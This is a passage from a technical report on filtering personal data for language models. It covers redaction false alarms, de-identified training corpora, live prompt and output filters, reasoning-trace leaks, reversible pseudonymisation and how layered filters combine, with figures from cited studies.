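Precision counts every false alarm equally, whether the filter removed a stray word or the answer to a sum. Another approach is to list the content that must be kept and check that it remains after filtering. Yashwant and colleagues did this with 100 synthetic résumés for warehouse jobs. Each résumé had nine identifiers to remove and six business terms to keep, such as the employer's name and "forklift operation".

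They compared four designs. All four removed the applicant's own name, which the system already had, and used patterns to find street addresses, ZIP codes and dates of birth. The designs differed in how they found other identifiers, especially referees' names.

| Design | How it finds unknown names | Identifiers caught | Terms kept | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns only | It has no method | 800 of 900 | 600 of 600 | 0.20 ms |
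| Presidio | Presidio, running a spaCy model | 900 of 900 | 600 of 600 | 37.59 ms |
| Hybrid | Presidio for names, patterns for the rest | 900 of 900 | 600 of 600 | 30.23 ms |
| Fast hybrid | spaCy's name finder alone, patterns for the rest | 900 of 900 | 600 of 600 | 13.48 ms |

The patterns missed all 100 referees' names. Finding the names took at most 38 milliseconds, while the language model's own reply took a median of 9,120 milliseconds, so saving time is a poor reason to accept those misses. Yashwant and colleagues recommend the fast hybrid.

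Every design kept every business term, so the test can't rank the designs on over-redaction. This is partly because the patterns are careful. The date pattern, for example, masks only dates that follow a label such as "DOB", which leaves years of employment alone. The rest is due to a stop-list the researchers wrote by hand to keep spaCy from masking "pallet jack" as a person. It cancels any detected name that contains a listed word. The perfect score therefore comes from a filter already adjusted to this kind of text.

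The résumés also share one layout, and the 600 terms are probably a few phrases repeated many times. There were few names, and they were uncommon as English words, which made the test easier for the rule that covers known names. That rule ignores capitalization and searches for each part of a name, so an applicant called Grant Mason could lose "grant applications" from his list of skills.

Precision doesn't always predict how much useful content survives filtering. *Towards Fair and Efficient De-identification* (2026) measured how much clinical information remained in hospital notes after filtering. Large language models had high recall and uncompetitive precision, but they preserved about as much clinical information as the other detectors. Their false alarms presumably fell mostly on words with little medical content. Only Presidio scored noticeably lower on clinical information, by about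 0.10.

*RedacBench* breaks a text into separate statements and counts how many of the non-sensitive ones a reader can still recover. When GPT-4.1 masked the sensitive parts, the score was 82.0 out of 100. Masking added almost nothing false, scoring 99.8 for faithfulness to the original. When GPT-4.1 instead revised the text to defeat an attacker's inferences, it introduced unsupported statements at a rate of 3.36%.

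### Models trained on filtered text

Filtering a training corpus also damages some of it, and researchers have tested whether the resulting models perform worse. The largest clinical experiment is by Vakili, Lamproudis and colleagues (2022), in *Downstream Task Performance of BERT Models Pre-Trained Using Automatically De-Identified Clinical Data*. They continued training a general Swedish BERT model on three versions of a 17.9-gigabyte set of records from Karolinska University Hospital. The first was unaltered, and the second replaced 83.9 million detected identifiers with surrogates. The third removed every sentence containing a detected identifier, which deleted 13.65% of sentences and shrank the data by about 19%.

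The table gives each model's F1 on six tasks, together with that of the original model before any clinical training.

| Task | No clinical training | Unaltered notes | Surrogates | Sentences deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assign diagnosis codes | 0.799 | 0.833 | 0.832 | 0.833 |
| Find identifiers | 0.910 | 0.941 | 0.941 | 0.929 |
| Find clinical terms | 0.803 | 0.858 | 0.861 | 0.854 |
| Judge how certain a note's diagnoses are | 0.635 | 0.732 | 0.736 | 0.731 |
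| Find diagnoses and label their certainty | 0.630 | 0.682 | 0.684 | 0.672 |
| Recognise adverse drug events | 0.183 | 0.199 | 0.191 | 0.199 |

Surrogates lowered scores by at most 0.008 and raised three of them. The largest drop from deleting sentences was 0.012, on the task of finding identifiers, which is unsurprising because the deleted sentences contained most of the examples. Clinical training itself raised scores by 0.016 to 0.097, so training on the filtered notes kept most of that benefit.

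The detector's precision, which ranged from 47% for ages to 98% for first names, helps explain why the damage was so small. At those rates, about 9 million of the 83.9 million spans were replaced wrongly. The corpus has about 2.8 billion words, so the filter corrupted roughly one word in 300.

*Building Patient Journeys in Hebrew* (2025) reports a similar result with a larger share of the text replaced. Its filter replaced about 5% of the words in a hospital's records, and a model trained on the filtered records performed almost as well as one trained on the originals.

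The Korean project *KLUE* (2021) found larger losses, even though its filtering was lighter. The project used patterns to find 16 types of identifier and replaced them with invented values, which changed 1.2% of its full corpus. It then trained the same model on original and filtered versions of one part of the corpus. With filtering, accuracy on judging whether one sentence follows from another fell from 81.60 to 78.50, and F1 on identifying relations between people, places and organisations fell from 65.25 to 62.79. Topic classification was unchanged, and reading comprehension improved slightly.

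*KLUE* calls these losses minimal and recommends light filtering as a good balance between performance and the risk of leaks. A drop of 3.1 points is not negligible, but it's hard to see why changing phone numbers and email addresses would make a model worse at inference. The drop may come from chance differences between two training runs, and one score per version isn't enough to tell.

#### Filtering the task data as well

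Pretraining text gives a model only general knowledge of a field. Errors in fine-tuning data could matter more, because there are fewer examples and each one teaches the task itself. Vakili, Henriksson and Dalianis (2024), in *End-to-end pseudonymization of fine-tuned clinical BERT models*, replaced personal data with surrogates in both kinds of data. They trained 300 models on five tasks and made 150 comparisons, of which 126 showed no significant difference. About seven or eight of the other 24 would be expected by chance.

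Surrogates in the fine-tuning data significantly worsened the same model's performance in only three results. The largest loss was on finding diagnoses and labelling their certainty, where F1 fell from 0.686 to 0.639. With a second, stronger detector, F1 fell only to 0.668, which was not a significant drop. This is consistent with false alarms causing the damage, but the two detectors also differed in other ways.

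The models fine-tuned on filtered data were also tested on filtered notes, but a hospital would run them on real ones. Earlier studies that trained models on altered text and tested them on real text found larger losses. According to the 2024 paper, Yeniterzi and colleagues trained a detector on records with surrogates and tested it on unaltered text. Its F1 was 0.728, compared with 0.862 for a detector trained on the original records. In a Swedish experiment by Berg and colleagues, the same kind of mismatch cut recall from 85% to 50%. Both studies trained models to find identifiers, the task that depends most on the replaced text.

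What replaces the removed identifiers also affects how well a model learns to detect them. *Enhancing Clinical Models with Pseudo Data for De-identification* (2025) compared pretraining on clinical notes with the identifiers blanked out and on notes with realistic values filled in. The realistic values led to better detectors, although poorly generated values could make detectors worse.

#### Placeholders that come back in the replies

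Average scores can hide a failure on the few tasks that need personal data. *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models* tested chat models fine-tuned on medical and legal conversations filtered with Presidio. The loss on general measures was small. Perplexity rose 4% on the medical data and 5% on the legal data, and the replies' similarity to the reference answers barely changed.

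The researchers then tested requests that required the model to use personal details it had been given, such as a question about a hospital's records. The model trained on unfiltered text never left a placeholder in its replies, while the one trained on filtered text avoided them in only 64.3% of medical replies and 84.8% of legal ones. The latter model had presumably learned from its training examples to write tags such as PERSON where a name should be. Surrogates would leave no tags to copy, though the researchers did not test them.

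Most of that loss would occur even with perfect precision, because the tags replace real identifiers. But Presidio also masked medication quantities as dates of birth and replaced the names of clinics and law firms with tags for people or dates, while leaving nearly half of the locations in the text.

Filtering a prompt can also weaken the answer without any change to the model. In *LLM-Redactor* (2026), a small Qwen model answered original and redacted versions of the same requests, and a judge model picked the better answer. It preferred the answer to the original in 78% of 50 requests with personal data and 80% of 50 requests with passwords and other secrets. A different judge preferred it in 15 cases out of 20. *LLM-Redactor* calls this a modest loss, but a preference rate doesn't measure how much worse the redacted answers were, and they could have been slightly vaguer or useless.

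### When over-redaction weakens privacy

Removing more text usually exposes fewer people, but it can make those who remain easier to find. In the housing note, a filter set at 0.50 leaves four names other than days of the week: Tobi, Okonjo, Hartley (a depot) and Decent Homes (a housing scheme). Someone who assumed that each of these names belonged to a person would be right half the time. At 0.30 the filter also masks Tobi, Hartley and Decent Homes, leaving only Dr Okonjo's name. This exposes one fewer person, but a program that collected every unmasked name would now find Dr Okonjo's with no false leads.

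Deleting a whole sentence, unlike replacing detected identifiers with placeholders, should also remove some identifiers that the detector missed. Vakili and colleagues found that sentences with detected identifiers had 1.69 of them on average, so identifiers tend to appear together. Removing too much in this way improved privacy but slightly reduced performance, as shown above.

False alarms can also weaken privacy indirectly, because operators loosen a filter that removes too much, as *StarCoder*'s developers did with single-word names. The stop-list that kept "pallet jack" from being masked also cancels every other detected name containing "jack", so the name of a referee called Jack Fontaine would reach the language model unmasked.

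## How should filters on prompts and model outputs be set?

A developer can filter a training corpus again if the first pass goes badly. A prompt can't be taken back once it has reached a model provider, so a filter on live traffic has to work the first time. Users are also waiting for their replies, and they often include personal data on purpose because they want the model to use it. Most conversations contain no personal data to filter.

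### Speed

In *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels*, Cisco's researchers timed four detectors on single chatbot conversations. The median delay was 20 milliseconds for their own detector, 27 for GLiNER2-PII, 77 for NVIDIA's GLiNER and 174 for Privacy Filter. Users would barely notice any of these delays, since a language model often takes several seconds to reply. A company with heavy traffic may still care about computing cost. Cisco's researchers suggest running a small detector on everything and one that needs more computing power only on what the small one flags.

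Replies are harder to filter than prompts because most chatbots display them as the model writes. A filter can't recognise a phone number from its first three digits, and the clue that identifies the number may come after it. Privacy Filter finds more identifiers when a clue follows them than when there is no clue, but a filter that releases each word immediately can't use later clues. Holding text back until the end of each sentence lets the filter use later clues in that sentence. If the model writes 60 tokens a second, a 30-token sentence would appear half a second late.

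### When true cases are rare

Cisco's detector found 97.6% of the payment card numbers in a synthetic benchmark, at a threshold that wrongly flagged 0.1% of real conversations. If one conversation in 1,000 contained a card number, a million conversations would include 1,000 with card numbers, and at those rates the detector would catch 976 of them. It would also wrongly flag 999 of the other 999,000. Precision would be 976 ÷ 1,975, or 49%, so about half the alarms would be false.

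| Conversations with a card number | Caught per million | False alarms per million | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 9,760 | 990 | 91% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 976 | 999 | 49% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 98 | 1,000 | 9% |

Precision depends much more on the base rate than on the detector's recall. If one in 1,000 conversations contained a card number, NVIDIA's GLiNER, which had a recall of 0.685 on the same benchmark, would still have a precision of 41%.

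An operator can estimate the base rate from the share of conversations that the detector flags, using (flagged share − false-positive rate) ÷ (recall − false-positive rate). If the detector flags 1,975 conversations per million, the estimated base rate is 0.1%. The estimate is sensitive to the false-positive rate. If that rate were 0.15% on the operator's own traffic instead of 0.1%, the same number of flags would imply about half as many card numbers.

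Lowering the threshold in this case would add many false alarms and catch few extra cards. Even if the detector caught every card at a false-positive rate of 0.5%, it would catch only 24 more cards per million conversations and raise 3,996 more false alarms, about 167 for each extra card. That is worthwhile only if missing a card number is at least 167 times as harmful as a false alarm.

A checksum is a better way to raise precision. Cisco's detector flags any number that the text presents as a card number and leaves the checksum test to a later step. If the false alarms were random digits, the checksum would reject about nine in ten of them and raise precision to 91%. The gain would be smaller if many of them were the test card numbers that programmers paste into chatbots, which pass the checksum.

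The right action depends on precision. At 49% precision, masking the number is reasonable, because a false alarm hides only one string of digits from the user. Blocking the whole reply would wrongly block about one reply for every card number caught. An operator can therefore use a low threshold for masking and a higher one for blocking. False alarms also add up across categories. Cisco's detector has 12 categories, each allowed a 0.1% false-positive rate, so it could wrongly flag up to 12,000 conversations per million.

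### When a name is the answer

Suppose the housing office from the earlier example has an assistant that searches its records. A repairs manager asks who reported damp at 27 Alder Close, and the correct reply is "Priya Raman". If a neighbour asks the same question, the assistant should withhold Raman's name. The detector gives the name a score of 0.96 both times, so no threshold can be right for both people. The operator has to use information outside the text, such as the user's login, and should preferably stop the assistant from searching records the user isn't allowed to see.

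Public figures raise a similar problem, because a filter that hides every name would stop an AI system from telling a user who the health minister is. OpenAI designed Privacy Filter to keep public information and mask what relates to a private individual. But a public figure also has private details, such as a home address, and an ordinary person may appear in the news only once. If a footballer shared the name Grant Mason with the housing office's fitter, a filter that left the footballer's name visible might also expose the fitter's.

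Cisco's detector flags identifiers whether or not they are private, and each application can have its own rule for handling them. For example, it flags an organisation's phone number, which Privacy Filter is meant to leave unflagged. An operator can change the rule without retraining the detector, but has to build the step that applies it. Privacy Filter takes less work to set up, provided that OpenAI's definition of private data suits the operator.

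*ReCoPII* (2026) tests this kind of judgement on synthetic dialogues in which a filter must mask some mentions of personal data and keep others. Flagging a mention that should be kept counts as a false positive. GPT-4o-mini had the highest F1, 0.61, of the three language models tested with prompts alone. Adding three worked examples to the prompt lowered its F1 to 0.51. The examples came from a different dataset, KDPII, so they may have taught the model a rule that didn't fit the test.

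### Masking what the question does not need

If an employer asks a model whether an applicant suits a senior research post, the model needs the applicant's education and work history but not their phone number. *PII-Bench* (Shen, Gu and colleagues, 2025; published at ACL 2026) tests whether systems can make this distinction. Each of its 2,842 samples has a description of one or more invented people, a question, and a list of the personal details needed to answer it. On average, a description contains 13.3 personal details, and answering the question requires 2.3 of them.

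The researchers masked 200 descriptions in different ways and had GPT-4o answer the questions. They scored each answer by its similarity to GPT-4o's answer when nothing was masked.

| Details masked | Share of personal details hidden | Answer quality |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| All | 1.00 | 0.52 |
| Only those the question does not need | 0.83 | 0.89 |

Selective masking preserved most of the answer quality, but the last row probably reflects perfect judgement about which details to mask. If the question needs 2.3 of 13.3 details, a system that made no mistakes would hide the other 11, or 83%, which is the share in the table. The result is therefore the best that selective masking could achieve, and a real filter would do worse.

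Shen and colleagues average the scores for privacy and answer quality, giving them equal weight. Selective masking gets 0.86 and full masking gets 0.76. Full masking would score higher if privacy counted for more than about 69% of the total.

Models from early 2025 were poor at judging what information a question needs. On descriptions of one person, GPT-4o had an F1 of 0.63 with a plain prompt and 0.72 with the best prompting method, compared with 0.95 for trained graduate students. Its performance fell sharply when a text described more than five people. Newer models would probably do better, but the test has no published results for them.

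A filter that protects prompts from an outside provider has to run before the text leaves the user's control, so it often depends on a small model. With a plain prompt, Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.33 and Qwen 2.5 7B scored 0.41. Qwen's score rose to 0.77 when Shen and colleagues gave it a list of the personal details in the text and asked it to choose from them. They note that such lists are rarely available in practice. An ordinary detector could supply one, but the list would lack any identifiers the detector missed.

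Scores for the complete task, which is to find the details and mask only the unneeded ones, are harder to interpret. GPT-4o scored 0.82 when given the list. About 81% of the details in the two main sets should be masked, so a system that masked everything on the list would have a precision of 0.81 and a recall of 1.00. If the benchmark calculates F1 in the usual way, that system would score 0.89, higher than GPT-4o, even though it would give users much worse answers.

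Masking everything also lowers scores on other tests. Rijo (2026), in *Anonymizing prompts cuts OpenAI's GPT-4o mini retrieval score by 60%*, reports that GPT-4o mini's retrieval score fell from 0.80 to 0.32 and that Qwen2.5-72B lost an average of 6.9 points across 11 benchmarks. Deleting the personal data lowered scores more than replacing it with tags.

### Conversations with several turns

People often reveal personal data over several messages. If an assistant asks for a phone number and the user replies with only digits, a filter that reads each message separately misses the context that identifies them as a phone number. In OpenAI's tests, Privacy Filter found only about a third as many phone numbers when no contextual clue came before them as when one did. The filter should therefore also read the earlier turns, even though it only needs to mask the newest.

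*PII-TRACE* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from the AI search company Perplexity, tests detectors on conversations with several turns. Cisco's paper cites it as evidence that detectors with high scores on other benchmarks can still flag a lot of harmless traffic. The same project produced PII-Tracer, a detector built much like Privacy Filter.

Perplexity has released a detector with this design, *pplx-pii-masking*, which has about 600 million parameters, marks nine categories, and reads up to 4,096 tokens at once. It also gives each conversation a single score for how sensitive it is. The accuracy figures reported in *pplx-pii-masking-MLX*, the version for Apple computers, depend heavily on the test. On the synthetic ai4privacy data, the detector's F1 was 0.95, counted by character. On 13,479 documents that Perplexity calls its v3 benchmark, precision was 0.41, recall 0.75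 and F1 0.53. At those rates, for every 1,000 characters of personal data, the detector would mask about 750, along with roughly 1,070 characters that the answer key treats as harmless.

Perplexity does not say whether the v3 benchmark is PII-TRACE, so these may not be scores on the published test. Even so, an operator who chose this detector for its ai4privacy result would badly underestimate its false alarms on harder text. The Apple version scores almost the same as the original and, at 779 megabytes, is small enough to filter prompts on a user's own laptop.

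Details that are harmless alone can also identify someone when combined. A user might mention being a nurse in one message, a small town in another, and a rare illness in a third. *Early Detection of Re-Identification Risk in Multi-Turn Dialogues* (2026) proposes a filter that keeps a running record of such details and sorts them by who supplied them. Lowering the threshold on a standard detector would not solve this, because no single message contains enough to identify anyone.

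### Reasoning that users can see

Many models write out their reasoning before answering, and some products display or log it. In *Safer Reasoning Traces*, Ahrend, Eder and colleagues (March 2026) measured how often personal data from a prompt reappeared in the output. They put one invented identifier in each prompt, then asked the model for it, under a policy that models should not repeat personal data. They tested six models, with 100 trials for each of 11 types of identifier.

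Models repeated the identifier in 52.3% of trials when asked directly and in 86.3% when asked to reason step by step. OpenAI's o3 leaked least, but its rate rose from 17% to 64%. The step-by-step prompt also required a final answer in a fixed format, so some of the increase may come from the more insistent request. The user had just supplied the data in these trials, so repeating it harms the user mainly when other people can read the reasoning or the logs.

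Ahrend and colleagues then compared five filters on the output. A rule-based filter checked for features such as an "@" sign or a run of 12 to 19 digits, a simple classifier used word frequencies, GLiNER2 searched for named categories, and two language models acted as judges.

| Filter | Recall | F1, all types equal | F1, weighted by risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | 0.414 | 0.472 | 0.632 |
| Simple classifier | 0.321 | 0.387 | 0.310 |
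| GLiNER2 | 0.560 | 0.544 | 0.841 |
| Judge: o4-mini | 0.492 | 0.597 | 0.682 |
| Judge: Claude Opus | 0.848 | 0.854 | 0.741 |

GLiNER2 leads the last column despite much lower recall than Opus because the score is weighted by risk. Card and social security numbers count nine times as much as names, job titles, employers or sex, and other types count three times as much. Card and social security numbers therefore make up 49% of the total weight, while the four lightest types make up 11%. GLiNER2 is the better choice for an operator worried about card numbers, and Opus is better for one worried about names.

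The best filter also depended on which model produced the output. Opus scored above 0.99 on the risk-weighted measure for output from Llama and Mixtral, but only 0.256 for DeepSeek-R1, whose reasoning is much longer. GLiNER2's lowest score was 0.619. An operator who changes the underlying model should test the output filter again.

The rules would probably do worse in use than in this test. They treat a hyphen as a sign of a social security number and a colon as a sign of a device address, and both are common in ordinary reasoning. They also have no pattern for names, employers, job titles or sex.

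Users seldom need an exact identifier in the reasoning, so a false alarm there does less harm than one in the final answer. The filter should therefore mask more readily in the reasoning, following the threshold rule from the section on remaining risk. A company can also hide the reasoning entirely, as happened with o3 in about 35% of trials.

### Replacing identifiers and restoring them afterwards

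Reversible replacement hides identifiers from an outside model without removing them from the user's reply. Suppose a housing officer asks for a letter to Priya Raman about the damp at 27 Alder Close:

1. A detector on the officer's computer finds the name and address.
2. The software replaces them with surrogates, such as Nadia Flint and 14 Birch Road, and keeps a private record of the changes.
3. The outside model writes a letter to Nadia Flint at 14 Birch Road.
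4. The software puts the real name and address back before the officer sees the letter.

The system in *Veil-Then-Reveal* (Elmahallawy, Shaaban and Carroll, 2026) encrypts phone, card and social security numbers into other numbers of the same length, and can decrypt them with a secret key. It replaces names, places, organisations and email addresses with surrogates from a list, and stores each original with its surrogate on the user's device. Each session uses a new key, so the provider can't link two conversations by looking for the same surrogate.

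The researchers compared the system with others on 664 user requests from the PUPA dataset and 1,000 ai4privacy documents. The table shows the share of personal values that reached the outside model and the share of the text that remained.

| Method | Leaked, PUPA | Text kept, PUPA | Leaked, ai4privacy | Text kept, ai4privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 95.1% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Veil-Then-Reveal | 27.0% | 95% | 2.9% | 99.1% |
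| Rescriber (placeholders) | 27.0% | 93% | 2.8% | 98.0% |
| Hide-and-Seek (a local model replaces names) | 19.8% | 86% | 5.2% | 96.5% |
| Staab and colleagues (a local model rewrites the text) | 6.5% | 62% | 1.9% | 76.7% |

Veil-Then-Reveal and Rescriber leaked almost the same amount because the leaks came from identifiers that the detector missed, and encryption protects only the identifiers that the detector finds. The leak rate was nine times as high on PUPA as on ai4privacy, so the 2.9% is a poor estimate of the rate for ordinary requests. On PUPA, 35% of requests still exposed at least one value.

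Restoration worked for every surrogate that came back unchanged. The outside models repeated only 42% to 80% of the surrogates, but replies often did not need to include them. On ai4privacy, 38.2% of the original values appeared in the final replies, compared with 38.4% without any protection. Restoration fails when the model alters a surrogate, for example by shortening "Nadia Flint" to "Ms F.".

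Dates need extra care. When the system encrypted each date separately, two dates in the same document kept their order only 53.6% of the time, which is about chance. Shifting both by the same number of days preserved the order every time. But the model was still given the real current date, so it often treated past events as future ones and got the tense right in only 5.2% of cases. Shifting the stated current date by the same amount raised this to 77.3%, slightly above the 73.2% for unprotected text.

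Reversible replacement makes false alarms less harmful, because a wrongly masked word reappears in the reply. Suppose a miss causes 70 units of harm, an ordinary false alarm 30, and a reversible one 10. The best threshold falls from 30 ÷ (30 + 70) = 0.30 to 10 ÷ (10 + 70) = 0.125. In the housing note, the lower threshold catches Dr Okonjo's name, which scored 0.18, without adding a false alarm.

False alarms can still cause errors. If the software swapped "Baxter" for another make of fan, the model might give advice about the wrong product, and restoring the brand name would make the advice look correct. The same thing happens when a question depends on a real identifier, such as whether 27 Alder Close is in a flood zone. In *Reversible Pseudonymisation of Documents Sent to External LLMs* (2026), the system's precision ranged from 76.4% to 93.5% on three datasets, so between about one in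 15 and one in four of its masks were false alarms.

Another option is to keep sensitive work away from the outside model. *Your files stay put* (Nuñez, 2026) describes a Perplexity product that sends the confidential parts of a task to a smaller model on the user's Mac and the rest to models in the cloud. A false alarm then gives some of the work to a weaker model but doesn't remove any text. A miss still sends confidential data to the cloud.

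### How layers combine

An operator can filter the training corpus and then filter the model's replies. An identifier from the corpus gets through only if the corpus filter misses it, the model reproduces it, and the output filter misses it too. If these events are independent, the chance is

corpus miss rate × chance of reproduction × output miss rate.

Suppose the training-data filter and the output filter each miss 10% of identifiers, and the model reproduces 1% of those left in its training text. Then 0.10 × 0.01 × 0.10 = 0.0001 of the identifiers, or 100 in a million, would get through.

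This is too optimistic, because the output filter only handles identifiers that the corpus filter missed, and those tend to be hard to detect. Suppose that nine in ten identifiers are ordinary and each filter misses 2% of them, while one in ten is unusual and each filter misses 82% of those. On its own, each filter misses 10% of all identifiers. But most of the identifiers that the corpus filter misses are unusual, so the output filter misses 68% of them.

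| Output filter | Misses among strings the corpus filter missed | Identifiers exposed per million |
|---|---|---|
| Independent of the corpus filter | 10% | 100 |
| Somewhat similar weaknesses | 17% | 170 |
| Trouble with the same unusual strings | 68% | 680 |
| Identical misses | 100% | 1,000 |

The 17% comes from the test by Bao and colleagues. Detectors in that test were 1.7 times as likely to miss an identifier that Custodian's product had left in place as one it had replaced. Differences in labelling caused some of that gap, and the misses of two filters built on the same model could overlap much more.

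The chance of reproduction also depends on which identifiers the filter misses, because a filter often misses every copy of a repeated string, and models memorise repeated strings most. If models were ten times as likely to reproduce the surviving identifiers, every figure in the last column would be ten times as high.

The middle factor, the chance that the model repeats an identifier, also offers little protection when an assistant finds the identifier in a document and adds it to the prompt. At the 86% rate that Ahrend and colleagues measured for step-by-step requests, two independent filters that each miss 10% of identifiers would expose about 8,600 per million, compared with 100 per million for training data.

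An operator can measure the overlap by collecting identifiers that the corpus filter missed in a labelled sample, then running the output filter on replies that contain them. If the output filter misses 40 of 100 identifiers, the last factor in the formula should be 0.40, whatever the filter's miss rate on ordinary text. The test should use replies written by the model because their wording may differ from that of the training text. For example, a reply that begins "Her email is" contains a clue that an email signature in the corpus may not have.
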